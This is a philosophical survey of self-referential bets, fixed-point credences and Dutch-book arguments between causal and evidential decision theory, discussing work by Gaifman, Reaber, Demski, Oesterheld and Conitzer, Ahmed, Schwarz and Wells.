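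Gaifman compares Mr. Z.'s offer to the liar paradox, in which a sentence attributes falsehood to itself. He proposes that Adam should ignore the offer when deliberating and take two boxes, because $20 is better than $10. The offer is still meaningful to everyone else. If Adam took one box on a whim, he would get his $100, probably to his surprise. The only reason Adam can't use the offer is that he is the one deliberating, just as Moore is the only person who can't sensibly say that it is raining but Moore doesn't believe it.

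Gaifman concludes from this that your reasons for choosing A may refer to A, but not to your choosing A. He allows an exception for signals to other people, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that she knows you chose to come. His rule implies that, while deliberating, you may not use any estimate of how likely you are to choose A.

The acceptance bet passes this test. If you accept by signing a slip of paper, your reason for signing is that signing pays a dollar, which refers only to the signing. With the surprise bet, the rule blocks the step that caused the trouble, which is reasoning from "I have good reason to sign" to "so I will probably sign" while deliberating. An agent who follows the rule and then signs wins. It is less clear whether she may reason that signing will pay *because* she has made no forecast. This thought is partly about her own choosing, but it doesn't use any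 estimate of what she will choose, and she needs it to tell what the bet is worth.

Gaifman's second case is less artificial. Clive asks Eve for a loan. She can refuse, which is worth 0 to her, or lend him the money, which has three possible results.

| | Repaid with interest (13) | Repaid without interest (7) | Money lost (−16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's own probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cassandra's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

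Cassandra, a gifted judge of people, warns Eve against the loan but also predicts that Eve will make it. If Eve weights Cassandra's probabilities at 0.8 and her own at 0.2, lending is worth −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's prediction false. If Eve then cut Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending would be worth +0.36, so she should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise Cassandra's weight again.

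Gaifman answers that Eve can't use an expert's advice to guide a choice and also use that choice to test the expert. She should ignore the prediction about herself and refuse the loan. She can add the failed prediction to Cassandra's record afterwards. This advice is sensible and lets Eve escape the loop. But she can foresee that the failed prediction will lower her opinion of Cassandra. Someone who thinks she should use all her freely available evidence will want a better reason for ignoring some of it than that using it would keep her from deciding.

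Gaifman requires that the agent's choice be probabilistically independent of everything she thinks it has no bearing on, which normally includes the past. An agent who is certain of determinism can't satisfy that requirement, since she regards her choice as conclusive evidence about the past. So she must either regard her choice as having some bearing on the ancient past, or stop using the connection that makes the determined-acceptance bet look like a sure win. Gaifman sees a similar conflict in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice has no bearing on the box according to our idea of causality, but does according to her idea of herself as an agent, backed by a long run of trials.

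### Choosing a credence as if it were an act

So far the agent has been choosing whether to accept, and her beliefs have been a by-product of that choice. In Hilary Greaves's epistemic decision theory, the options are credences, and they are valued for their accuracy. In her case Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of making it across equals his credence that he will. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers unconfident employees, so if her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. What credences should Bob and Alice have?

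Reaber argues that a rational credence in such cases must be a fixed point, a credence that is correct given its own effect on the facts. Let f(x) be the chance that results from having credence x. If you know your own credence and f, you know the chance. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, your credence must match any chance you know, so x must equal f(x). For Bob, every credence from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. For Alice, f(x) = 1 − x, so the only fixed point is one half.

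Accuracy gives a different standard. One common measure is squared error, which is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, so lower is better. The expected squared error of having credence x is then:

f(x) · (1 − x)² + (1 − f(x)) · x²

At credence x, Bob's expected inaccuracy is x(1 − x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and greatest when x is one half. Alice's is 1 − 3x + 3x², which is lowest when x is one half. If we judge credences by expected accuracy, Bob should be certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail, and Alice should have a credence of one half. Reaber thinks that accuracy favors the extremes for Bob, but he finds it implausible that rationality requires them.

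In both cases, the most accurate credence is a fixed point only by coincidence. Suppose a leaper's chance of success rises linearly from 10% with no confidence to 90% with complete confidence, so that f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. His only fixed point is one half.

| Credence | Expected error for Bob (chance x) | Expected error for Alice (chance 1 − x) | Expected error for the third leaper (chance 0.1 + 0.8x) |
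|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The third leaper's fixed point is the least accurate credence he could have. He would be more accurate if he were certain of success, but he would then be certain of something he knew had only a 90% chance. Aiming for accuracy would therefore make him deliberately overconfident, which most people would hesitate to call a purely intellectual virtue.

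Causal and evidential theorists agree about all three leapers and employees, because the credence causes the chance. They disagree if a reliable predictor has already foreseen the credence and set the chance to match, a situation that Reaber calls Newcombian feedback. An evidential theorist uses the same formula as before, since a credence is still evidence of the chance that goes with it. A causal theorist holds the chance fixed. If p is the agent's present estimate of the chance, she expects a credence of x to have a squared error of:

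(x − p)² + p(1 − p)

Expected inaccuracy is lowest when her credence x equals p, her best estimate of the chance, so she should adopt that estimate. But the credence she adopts is evidence of what the predictor foresaw, so she may have to revise her estimate. In the predicted version of Leap, she can stop at any credence. At 0.3, for example, she expects the chance to be 0.3, and every other credence looks less accurate. In the third leaper's case, if she starts out certain of success, she moves to 0.9, then to 0.82, then to about 0.76, and continues down towards one half. In Promotion, she also ends up at one half, as long as her revisions are small.

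So where a predictor sets the chance, causal reasoning leads to fixed points, and evidential reasoning can lead away from them. This favours the causal theory, since a person who knows her credence is overconfident isn't estimating the chance. But this advantage disappears when the credence causes the chance, because both theories then lead the third leaper away from his only fixed point.

*Epistemic utilities and decision theories* (Pruss 2025) gives a case that looks worse for causal theorists. If you choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla, you learn something about your tastes. Suppose your credence that you have a greater propensity to choose chocolate is 0.5, and that it will rise to 0.6 if you eat chocolate, fall to 0.4 if you eat vanilla, and stay at 0.5 if you eat nothing. You care only about the accuracy of this credence. On the evidential calculation, eating either flavour has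 an expected squared error of 0.24, against 0.25 for eating nothing. On the causal calculation, eating either has an expected squared error of 0.26, because you assess your new credence using your present credence of 0.5. It therefore seems that, on the causal theory, you should never eat ice cream.

Pruss says he finds the case confusing, and asks whether restricting the theory to ratifiable options would help. He thinks that eating nothing is ratifiable, and with these numbers it is, but so is eating chocolate. On the supposition that you eat chocolate, your credence is 0.6, and relative to that credence the expected error is 0.24 for a credence of 0.6 and 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. Eating vanilla is ratifiable for the same reason. A causal theorist who picks the best ratifiable option can therefore have some ice cream, though a theory that permits any ratifiable option also permits her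 to eat nothing.

### When no credence is correct

Some functions from credence to chance have no fixed point. Reaber imagines that you are about to ask out your classmate Laila, who can tell what you are thinking and will say yes if and only if you don't believe that she will. The same problem arises for credences if her chance of saying yes drops suddenly from high to low as your credence passes one half, because whatever your credence is, you know it is wrong.

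The surprise bet can put an agent in this position about her own choice. Suppose she reliably takes whichever option has the higher value. Then no value of a is correct. If a is 0.9 or lower, accepting is worth a dollar, so she will accept, and a should have been 1. If a is above 0.9, accepting would lose her money, so she will decline, and a should have been 0.

The difficulty comes from the sudden drop. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer's to argue that forecasters can normally publish an election forecast that voters' reactions won't falsify, because the expected result will normally vary continuously with the forecast. Reaber applies the same theorem to credences. If the chance of accepting varies continuously with the credence, there is at least one fixed point. For example, if the agent's chance of accepting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as a rises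 from 0.85 to 0.95, a credence of about 0.864 is correct. A gradual fall is probably more realistic than a sudden drop, since real people don't have perfectly sharp credences or perfect knowledge of them. Reaber thinks such considerations make a passable case that no dilemma of this kind arises for people like us, although he describes a guessing game that still worries him.

He rejects the suggestion that getting as close as possible to a fixed point is good enough. He thinks that if you know the chance is 0.61, a credence of 0.5 isn't excused just because the gap is small.

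### Picking the best fixed point

If several credences are fixed points, the agent needs a way to choose between them. Reaber suspects that theoretical rationality provides no informative way to do so. In Abram Demski's account of fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), the agent chooses on practical grounds, taking the fixed point with the highest expected utility. Demski credits Scott Garrabrant with the name and several other people with parts of the idea.

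An agent in FixDT begins with a function, rather than a set of credences. The function takes any credences the agent might adopt to the credences that would then be correct. The agent finds the function's fixed points and adopts the one it expects to have the best results. Bob would be certain that he will clear the chasm. Alice would have a credence of one half, since that is her only fixed point.

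This gives the agent a reason, based on what it wants, to hold one belief rather than another, but only when both would be correct. James would want more than that. The third leaper's only fixed point gives him a 50% chance of surviving, while complete confidence would give him 90%. An agent that follows FixDT accepts the lower chance because it won't adopt a credence it knows to be mistaken, which will seem like a lot to give up for calibration to anyone facing the leap.

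In FixDT, actions can also be self-fulfilling beliefs, much as in Velleman's account of intention. Suppose a robot's arm signs a betting slip whenever the robot's credence that it will sign is above one half. Certainty that it will sign and certainty that it won't are both fixed points. With the acceptance bet, the first is worth $1 and the second is worth nothing, so the robot becomes certain that it will sign, and signs. With the refusal bet, it becomes certain that it won't sign.

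This robot's best option is to decline the surprise bet, because the only belief that reliably moves its arm is the belief that loses the bet. It would do better with an arm that signed with a probability equal to its credence that it will sign. Every credence would then be a fixed point, and the best one would be 0.9, the highest credence that doesn't count as belief. The robot would sign nine times in ten and win whenever it signed, for an average of 90 cents.

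A more serious problem is how the robot could learn what its beliefs control, since it sees only what happens under the credences it adopts. Suppose it assigns probability 0.25 to the truth about its arm and 0.75 to a false hypothesis on which the correct credence is always half of whatever credence it adopts. If it considers being certain that it will sign the acceptance bet, the correct credence is 1 on the true hypothesis and 0.5 on the false one, for a weighted average of 0.625. So certainty doesn't look like a fixed point to the robot, and only 0 does. The robot becomes certain that it won't sign, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one remains just as probable to the robot, and the robot never collects its dollar.

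Demski thinks a robot may still be able to learn about attractive fixed points, where a credence that is slightly off produces results that push it closer to the fixed point. It would have more trouble with repulsive ones, where small errors grow. But the attractive fixed points may not be the good ones. A news network that honestly forecasts bank runs might find that each forecast slightly increases the number of runs, so it has to keep raising its forecasts. The network could deliberately forecast too few runs, but then it would no longer be reporting its real estimate, and viewers who noticed could correct for the bias.

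### From a reason to accept to a reason to believe

Evidential and causal theorists both judge a bet on P by how likely P is on the supposition that they accept the bet, so either can have a good reason to accept without believing P. To infer P from its likelihood on that supposition, an agent also needs to believe that she will accept.

A reason to accept can help provide that belief, because people tend to do what they have reason to do. In the acceptance bet, the bettor can draw this inference without harm. She sees that accepting pays, expects to accept, and so expects to win. In the surprise bet, drawing the inference makes its conclusion false. The refusal bet shows that a reason to believe a proposition does not always provide a reason to bet on it.

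The prize has a similarly indirect effect. A larger prize gives her a stronger reason to accept the acceptance bet. It is also evidence that she will win, but only because it makes her more likely to accept. Raising the prize on the surprise bet to $1,000 makes that bet more attractive but also harder to win, because an agent who knows how much she would like $1,000 will find it hard not to expect that she will accept.

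## Whether losing money counts against a theory

In Betting on the Past, a causal agent takes Bet 1 and is certain to lose a dollar, while an evidential agent takes Bet 2 and is certain to win one. The agent must take one of the bets, and someone who must choose between two bad prospects can lose money without making a mistake. The loss would be stronger evidence against causal decision theory if the agent could decline both bets.

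### A right to decline

Suppose Billie lets Suzie decline both bets for free by keeping her hand still. The U of Bet 1 remains 11Cr(P) − 1, the U of Bet 2 remains 11Cr(P) − 10, and declining has a U of 0. Since Suzie is certain of determinism, her credence in P equals her credence that she will take Bet 2. Bet 2 is always worth 9 less than Bet 1, so if she knows that she follows U, she expects not to take it. Cr(P) is then close to 0, so Bet 1 is worth about −$1 and she declines.

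Declining is also the only ratifiable option. If she declines, P is false and both bets would lose. If she takes Bet 1, P is also false, so declining would have been better. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, and Bet 1 would have paid $10 instead of $1.

She can still lose money if she doesn't know herself well. Bet 1 has a positive U whenever Cr(P) is above 1/11, or about 0.09. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will take Bet 2, and acts on that credence without deliberating further, she values Bet 1 at $1.20, takes it and loses a dollar.

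Even when she declines, she ends up a dollar poorer than an evidential agent, who takes Bet 2. But a causal theorist can say that this dollar, like the million in Newcomb's problem, was never available to her. P is false if she declines, so Bet 2 would have cost her $10.

### Adversarial Offer

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case called Adversarial Offer, in which a causal agent loses money on average even though he can decline for free. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, whatever he does. He has no coin or other device whose result she can't foresee.

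Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if her prediction was wrong. His expected result, given that he buys it, is therefore:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

So each box has a V of −$0.25, and an evidential agent buys neither.

To find U, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that she predicted he would buy box 1 and box 2, and let p₀ be his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, which has probability p₀ + p₂. Box 2 contains money with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be one half or more. For that box:

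U ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Suppose his credences are 0.6 that she predicted box 1, 0.3 that she predicted box 2, and 0.1 that she predicted neither. Box 1 then has a U of $0.20 and box 2 a U of $1.10, so he buys box 2. As soon as he has paid his dollar, he thinks there is only a 25% chance that the box contains $3, so he now values it at 75 cents.

Each box works like a determined-refusal bet, since it tends to contain money only if he doesn't buy it. With a single such bet, an agent who expects to accept has reason to decline. With two boxes, if he expects to buy one, the other looks worth buying, and if he expects to buy neither, both look worth buying.

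The case also gives other people a reason to exploit a causal agent. Anyone who can predict him fairly well can make money by selling him boxes, whereas nobody profits from putting him in Newcomb's problem.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer might still get lucky and find $3, so Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to make the loss certain. A Dutch book is a set of deals that an agent accepts one by one, though together they guarantee her a loss. To construct one, they add a choice before the sale rather than letting the buyer return the box for a small fee once he regrets buying it, because if he foresaw that he would return it, he might not buy it in the first place.

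The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her 20 cents, she won't make Tuesday's offer. He knows that if he refuses, he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and, like an onlooker, expects it to lose him 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents to avoid the larger expected loss.

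This loss is certain because he pays 20 cents and gets nothing back, whether or not the seller's prediction was right. If he had refused both offers, he would have kept all his money.

An evidential agent who expected to reason causally on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. The seller would rather he refused, since she expects to make 25 cents on Tuesday. Paying is a sensible precaution for someone who expects to choose badly the next day, so the problem is Tuesday's choice.

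One might object that the seller is cheating, because a bookmaker who knows more than her customers can take money from anyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a third person could make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller would then know no more about their contents than the buyer does.

### Whether anyone could predict the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies that a causal theorist could make. One is that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough to set up the case, but the seller doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose she correctly predicts 55% of the time which box the buyer will choose, and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in the other one. One box still has a U of at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1, or 5 cents, so he buys. She pays out an average of 0.45 × 2.10, or about 94 cents, and keeps the rest of his dollar.

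Most people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller could also predict a deterministic computer program perfectly by reading its code.

The buyer might protect himself by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller has put $3 in one of the boxes and can't foresee the toss, the buyer finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But the standard causal theory never gives him a reason to prefer tossing. The U of tossing is the average of the U of each box, so it is never higher than the U of the better-looking box. He might toss the coin if the boxes looked equally good, but he could just as well break the tie by always buying box 1.

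The seller may also foresee that the buyer will toss a coin, even if she can't foresee how it will land. If she leaves both boxes empty when she predicts a toss, she still isn't guaranteed a profit, because a buyer who suspects this may keep his dollar. In another version, she watches him choose and removes any money from the boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal agent won't do it, and he faces the original problem again.

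This seller does interfere with the boxes as well as predict, and a causal theorist might object to that. But the buyer knows the seller's rules and can still decline for free.

### Whether the case is relevant

Another reply is that the case is irrelevant because causal decision theory isn't meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to objecting that someone tested a car underwater. They answer that their case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists treat as a showcase for their theory. Even if the case fell outside the theory's scope, people would still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

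A causal theorist could instead accept the case and defend paying on Monday, since plans often change for good reasons. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem will scan the agent's brain tomorrow. Today a causal agent would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the prediction. After the scan, she would take both boxes if she were still free to choose. Evidential agents likewise commit to one box in advance if they can, but otherwise take both once they have seen what the boxes contain.

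In these examples, the change occurs because the causal agent loses her influence over the prediction, or because the evidential agent learns what is in the boxes. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes. He values the purchase differently when it is in the future than when he is making it.

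### Keeping two boxes but not buying one

Many causal theorists would rather revise their theory than buy a box, but they want to keep causal dominance, and with it the advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dominance doesn't require buying a box, because buying one that turns out to be empty is worse than declining.

Restricting him to ratifiable options doesn't settle the matter, because none of his three options is ratifiable. If he supposes that he buys one box, the other looks better, and if he supposes that he buys neither, both look worth buying. Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if the seller couldn't foresee that he would do it, but not if she could and left both boxes empty whenever she foresaw it.

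In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, whichever box he ends up with has an even chance of containing $3. He can expect a profit, so he shouldn't pay on Monday, and he does better than an evidential agent. If the predictor can foresee how it will end, Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He allows that there may be no rational advice to give at this point. Someone who expects to buy a box anyway could then reasonably pay 20 cents to stop himself.

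Whether this answer succeeds depends on the predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller predicts what the buyer will do, and she is right 75% of the time however he comes to do it. So the less comfortable version is the relevant one, and there Schwarz's theory neither requires nor clearly forbids a losing purchase. Since the buyer can keep his dollar by declining, he could reasonably expect firmer advice.

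A revised theory could also tell him to follow the policy he would have committed to in advance. On Monday, a policy of refusing both offers is better than paying, whatever the seller predicted, so he keeps his 20 cents. But this doesn't help if Tuesday's offer is the only choice he faces. It can also make what an agent should do depend on whether she faced an unrelated decision earlier. Suppose that on Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. On one version of this theory, she should take one box on Saturday because she would have committed to that on Thursday, but she should take both if she had no decision to make about a peppermint.

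Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise credences. A buyer who can't settle on one set of credences might consider several, including one under which box 1 is probably empty and another under which box 2 is probably empty. He then values each option by the set that makes it look worst. If each box has only a 25% chance of containing money under one of these sets, buying either box has a worst-case value of −$0.25, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is worth $1,000 more under any credences.

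In other cases, the same caution can make an agent miss out on money. Suppose an agent facing the determined-acceptance bet considers every act-credence from 0.1 to 0.9. Accepting has a U of −$0.80 in the worst case, so she turns down a bet that she is certain she would win if she accepted.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests a different kind of caution for a closely related case. In his example, an agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst result, which gives that chance less weight. By this rule, a box in Adversarial Offer that has probability p of containing money is worth 3p² − 1 dollars. If p is one half for both boxes, each is worth −$0.25, and the buyer declines. But if he expects to decline and thinks it 75% likely that the seller foresaw this, each box has at least a 75% chance of containing money and is worth at least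 about $0.69, so he again wants to buy one. Solomon acknowledges that risk aversion can't recommend the safe option at all credences.

The remaining reply is to give up causal dominance and adopt a theory on which the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, most obviously evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to standard causal decision theory. But an agent with imprecise credences can decline the boxes and still obey dominance, so the case does not rule out every causal theory.

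### A bet made in the same act as the choice

Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit any difference between an agent's causal and evidential values without predicting anything. Demski's original argument, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses Death in Damascus. The man thinks he is equally likely to stay or flee. When he chooses, he can also make a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He gives himself a 50% chance of escaping Death, so the bet has a U of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and he takes it.

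Once he has chosen a city, he is certain that Death will find him there. The bookmaker now offers him 0.5 if he agrees to pay 3 should he survive, and because of that certainty he also accepts this deal. He then loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies. If he dies, he has paid 1 and received 0.5. If he lives, he has also won 3, but he owes the bookmaker the same amount.

He makes the side bet even though he foresees the second deal. The bookmaker will offer that deal whether or not he makes the side bet, and he expects to accept it either way, so the side bet still seems to add 0.5 to his prospects when he chooses.

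Demski later revised the argument so that the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket before the choice and buys it back during the choice. In the determined-acceptance bet, for example, suppose an agent who is certain of determinism has an act-credence of 0.9. Accepting then has a U of $0.80 and a V of $1. If she accepts, the ticket pays her the result of the bet minus 80 cents, so she receives 20 cents if she wins the bet and owes $1.80 if she loses. If she declines, the ticket is void.

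Before she chooses, the bookmaker offers her the ticket for 10 cents. She is 90% confident that she will accept, and certain that she will win if she does. The ticket is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 cents, or 18 cents, and she buys it. As she chooses, he offers to buy it back for 5 cents. If she declines the bet, the ticket is worthless. If she accepts, its causal value is:

0.9 × $0.20 − 0.1 × $1.80 = $0

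So she sells the ticket back in either case. She has lost 5 cents on it, although she has learned nothing since she bought it.

This result depends on her act-credence staying at 0.9 until she chooses. If she deliberates until she is certain that she will accept, U rises to $1, the ticket is worth its full 20 cents to her, and she keeps it. Demski recognizes that the argument doesn't apply to acts an agent is certain she won't take, and that the possible loss shrinks as an act becomes less likely. But he thinks real agents are seldom certain what they will do. He concludes that an agent's causal and evidential values should agree for any act she might take, which is a weaker claim than that she should be an evidential agent.

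A more basic objection is that the ticket's value depends causally on her choice. Ordinary Dutch book arguments use bets on events the bettor doesn't affect, such as horse races. A ticket that pays only if she accepts gives her a new reason to accept or decline, so her old credences may no longer apply once she owns it.

One reader's comment on *Dutch-Booking CDT* illustrates the problem. An agent slightly prefers the left path to the right. She thinks that if she takes the right path, it will probably be because a cosmic ray has hit her. A bet large enough to exploit this belief would give her a good reason to go right, so going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray.

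Demski replies that people can bet on an election they vote in, and that the bookmaker can keep the stakes too small to affect the choice. Small stakes should work when one option is clearly better than the others. They work less well in Death in Damascus, where the options are exactly tied and any stake can determine the choice. Philosophers such as Levi and Spohn, who think a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her own acts, would object earlier, when the bookmaker offers the ticket.

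### Losing through a sequence of choices

While she is choosing, a causal agent ignores what her act would reveal about the past, but she uses that evidence once she has chosen. Ahmed argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that this can lead to a guaranteed loss, and he blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts.

His Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, has two stages. The agent first chooses one box or two. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected her to take one box. Before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 if she is right and loses $75 if she is wrong, while a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 if she is right and loses $25 if she is wrong.

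| | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

Once she has chosen her boxes, she is confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she bets on accuracy. But whether she takes one box or two, the resulting sequence of choices is causally dominated. Taking one box and betting on accuracy is $50 worse in both columns than taking two and betting on inaccuracy, and taking two and betting on accuracy is $50 worse in both than taking one and betting on inaccuracy. Ahmed argues that if causal theorists won't choose a single act that they know to be worse than an alternative, they shouldn't choose such a sequence of acts either.

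Schwarz replies that at each stage the agent controls only her current choice, so she should treat her later choice like someone else's. If two people both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, each does as well as she can given the other's choice, although both would have been better off if they had cooperated. Similarly, an agent who takes one box, knowing that she will bet on accuracy, can't bring about the better sequence by changing her first choice alone.

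This seems a good reply, and the payoffs support it. On Schwarz's preferred best-equilibrium theory, a causal agent takes one box and bets on accuracy, as an evidential agent does. If the prediction was right, this earns $125, while the two undominated sequences earn $75 and −$25. So Newcomb Insurance may be a problem for someone who wants dominance to hold for whole sequences, but it doesn't show that causal agents end up poor.

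Ahmed's Psycho Insurance does involve a sure loss. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and pays her $1 if the predictor didn't. Afterwards, she can take a bet that pays 50 cents if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. If she presses the button and takes the bet, she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was, though she could have lost nothing by doing neither.

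Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* finds three apparent equilibria at the first stage, given that the agent will take the bet. Pressing the button is worth −$0.50, not pressing is worth +$0.50, and remaining undecided is worth $0. On the best-equilibrium theory, she doesn't press, even if she initially thought she would. The permissive theory, which allows any option that looks best once chosen, seems to let her press and lose 50 cents.

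Schwarz questions whether pressing is stable even on the permissive theory. If the agent is confident that the predictor expected her to press, perhaps she would stay confident even if she didn't press. She would then think the prediction was wrong, refuse the bet and lose nothing, which would be better than pressing. Best-equilibrium theorists don't need to settle this question, which gives them an advantage here.

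### A loss for evidential agents

Evidential agents can lose money too. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, Wells first distinguishes good choices from good opportunities. Suppose an observer puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing in it for anyone else. A transparent box contains $1,000. If blue-eyed people take only the opaque box and green-eyed people take both, the blue-eyed people end up richer than the green-eyed people, but each has left $1,000 behind. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are rich for the same reason, because the predictor gives better opportunities to people like them.

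Wells uses a fair coin to make the opportunities equal. A box contains a $6,000 check if the coin landed heads and a $4,000 invoice if it landed tails. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Wells also adds a predictor and a light. Without them, it seems obvious that the agent should take the box for free.

| | Predicted to take it for free | Predicted to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | light on | light on or off, by a coin toss |
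| Invoice in the box | light on or off, by a coin toss | light off |

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. For simplicity, suppose she thinks the predictor is perfect. If she sees the light is on, buying the box is a sure sign that it contains the check, while taking it for free leaves a one-third chance of the invoice. If she sees the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign that it contains the invoice, while buying it leaves a one-third chance of the check.

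| | V of buying | V of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So an evidential agent who looks at the light will buy the box, whatever she sees. Before she looks, she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she buys the box and to gain $1,000 on average if she takes it for free. She therefore pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

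An evidential theorist might reply that the agent loses money only because she can't commit herself in advance. If she could, she would take the box without paying the fee. Behind this reply is the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves to a plan. Meacham (2010) discusses this principle in *Binding and Its Consequences* and finds it in a paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne.

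In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another, within two minutes. Each piece is worth having, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden. No single piece determines whether she is expelled, so she takes them all, whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. It seems fair to blame her expulsion on her inability to commit herself, but Meacham rejects the general principle. Wells rejects it too, and points out that causal agents in his case can't bind themselves either, yet do better than evidential agents.

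In any case, the principle wouldn't stop causal agents from losing money in Adversarial Offer. If the buyer could bind himself on Monday, he wouldn't pay the 20 cents. But because the seller has already made her prediction, on the standard causal theory he would bind himself to buy whichever box looked better, and he would still lose 25 cents on average.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidential agents do worse with the same opportunities. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents face different situations because each has different evidence about what she will do after looking at the light. Weatherson replies that this is equally true in Newcomb's problem, where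 a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If such differences make comparing earnings unfair, evidential theorists can't use one-boxers' higher earnings in Newcomb's problem as an argument for their theory.

### Bad choices and bad situations

Average earnings can also depend on payoffs unrelated to the theories' disagreement. In Weatherson's signalling game, evidential agents earn less on average than followers of one causal theory. The two theories give the same advice if a coin lands heads and differ only if it lands tails, but most of the causal agents' advantage comes from a possible prize of 400 after heads. With any prize between zero and 60, both theories would still give the same advice as before, but evidential agents would earn more on average. The size of that prize doesn't seem relevant to which advice about tails is rational.

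A better test is to hold fixed the facts the agent couldn't influence and ask whether she had a better option. By this test, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty made the best of a bad situation. Suzie did too when she took Bet 1, since Bet 2 would have cost her $10.

The test favours the causal theory. An evidential theorist can object that Bet 2 was hardly an opportunity for Suzie, since nobody with her past takes it. Ahmed makes a related point using Frankfurt cases, in which someone acts for her own reasons but another person would make her do the same thing if she wavered. He argues that anyone who defends causal decision theory by appealing to unequal opportunities must say that certain opportunities exist even in those cases.

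Adversarial Offer is harder for causal theorists because the buyer fails their own test. Three times in four, his box is empty and he would have been a dollar better off declining. He can't blame the seller's prediction, since declining costs nothing whatever she predicted. He also can't call the purchase an ordinary gamble that went wrong, because he expects to lose money as soon as he knows which box he is buying.

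Wells's evidential agent also makes an avoidable payment of $2,000, but she does it to stop herself from later spending $3,000 on a box she could have for free. Causal theorists think that later purchase is a waste of money, while evidential theorists think it is justified by what it indicates about the box. They disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, so the case is unlikely to persuade anyone who has already taken a side. Adversarial Offer doesn't rely on that disagreement, because someone who accepts causal dominance can still refuse both boxes.

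Some losses are hard to classify. In a case of Gallow's that Schwarz discusses, an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has foreseen which box she will end up with. That box is empty, the next one contains $100, and the one before it contains a bill for $100. Once she has a box, swapping is $40 better than keeping it, whether or not the predictor expected her to swap. So a causal agent swaps and ends up $60 poorer, while an evidential agent keeps her first box and breaks even.

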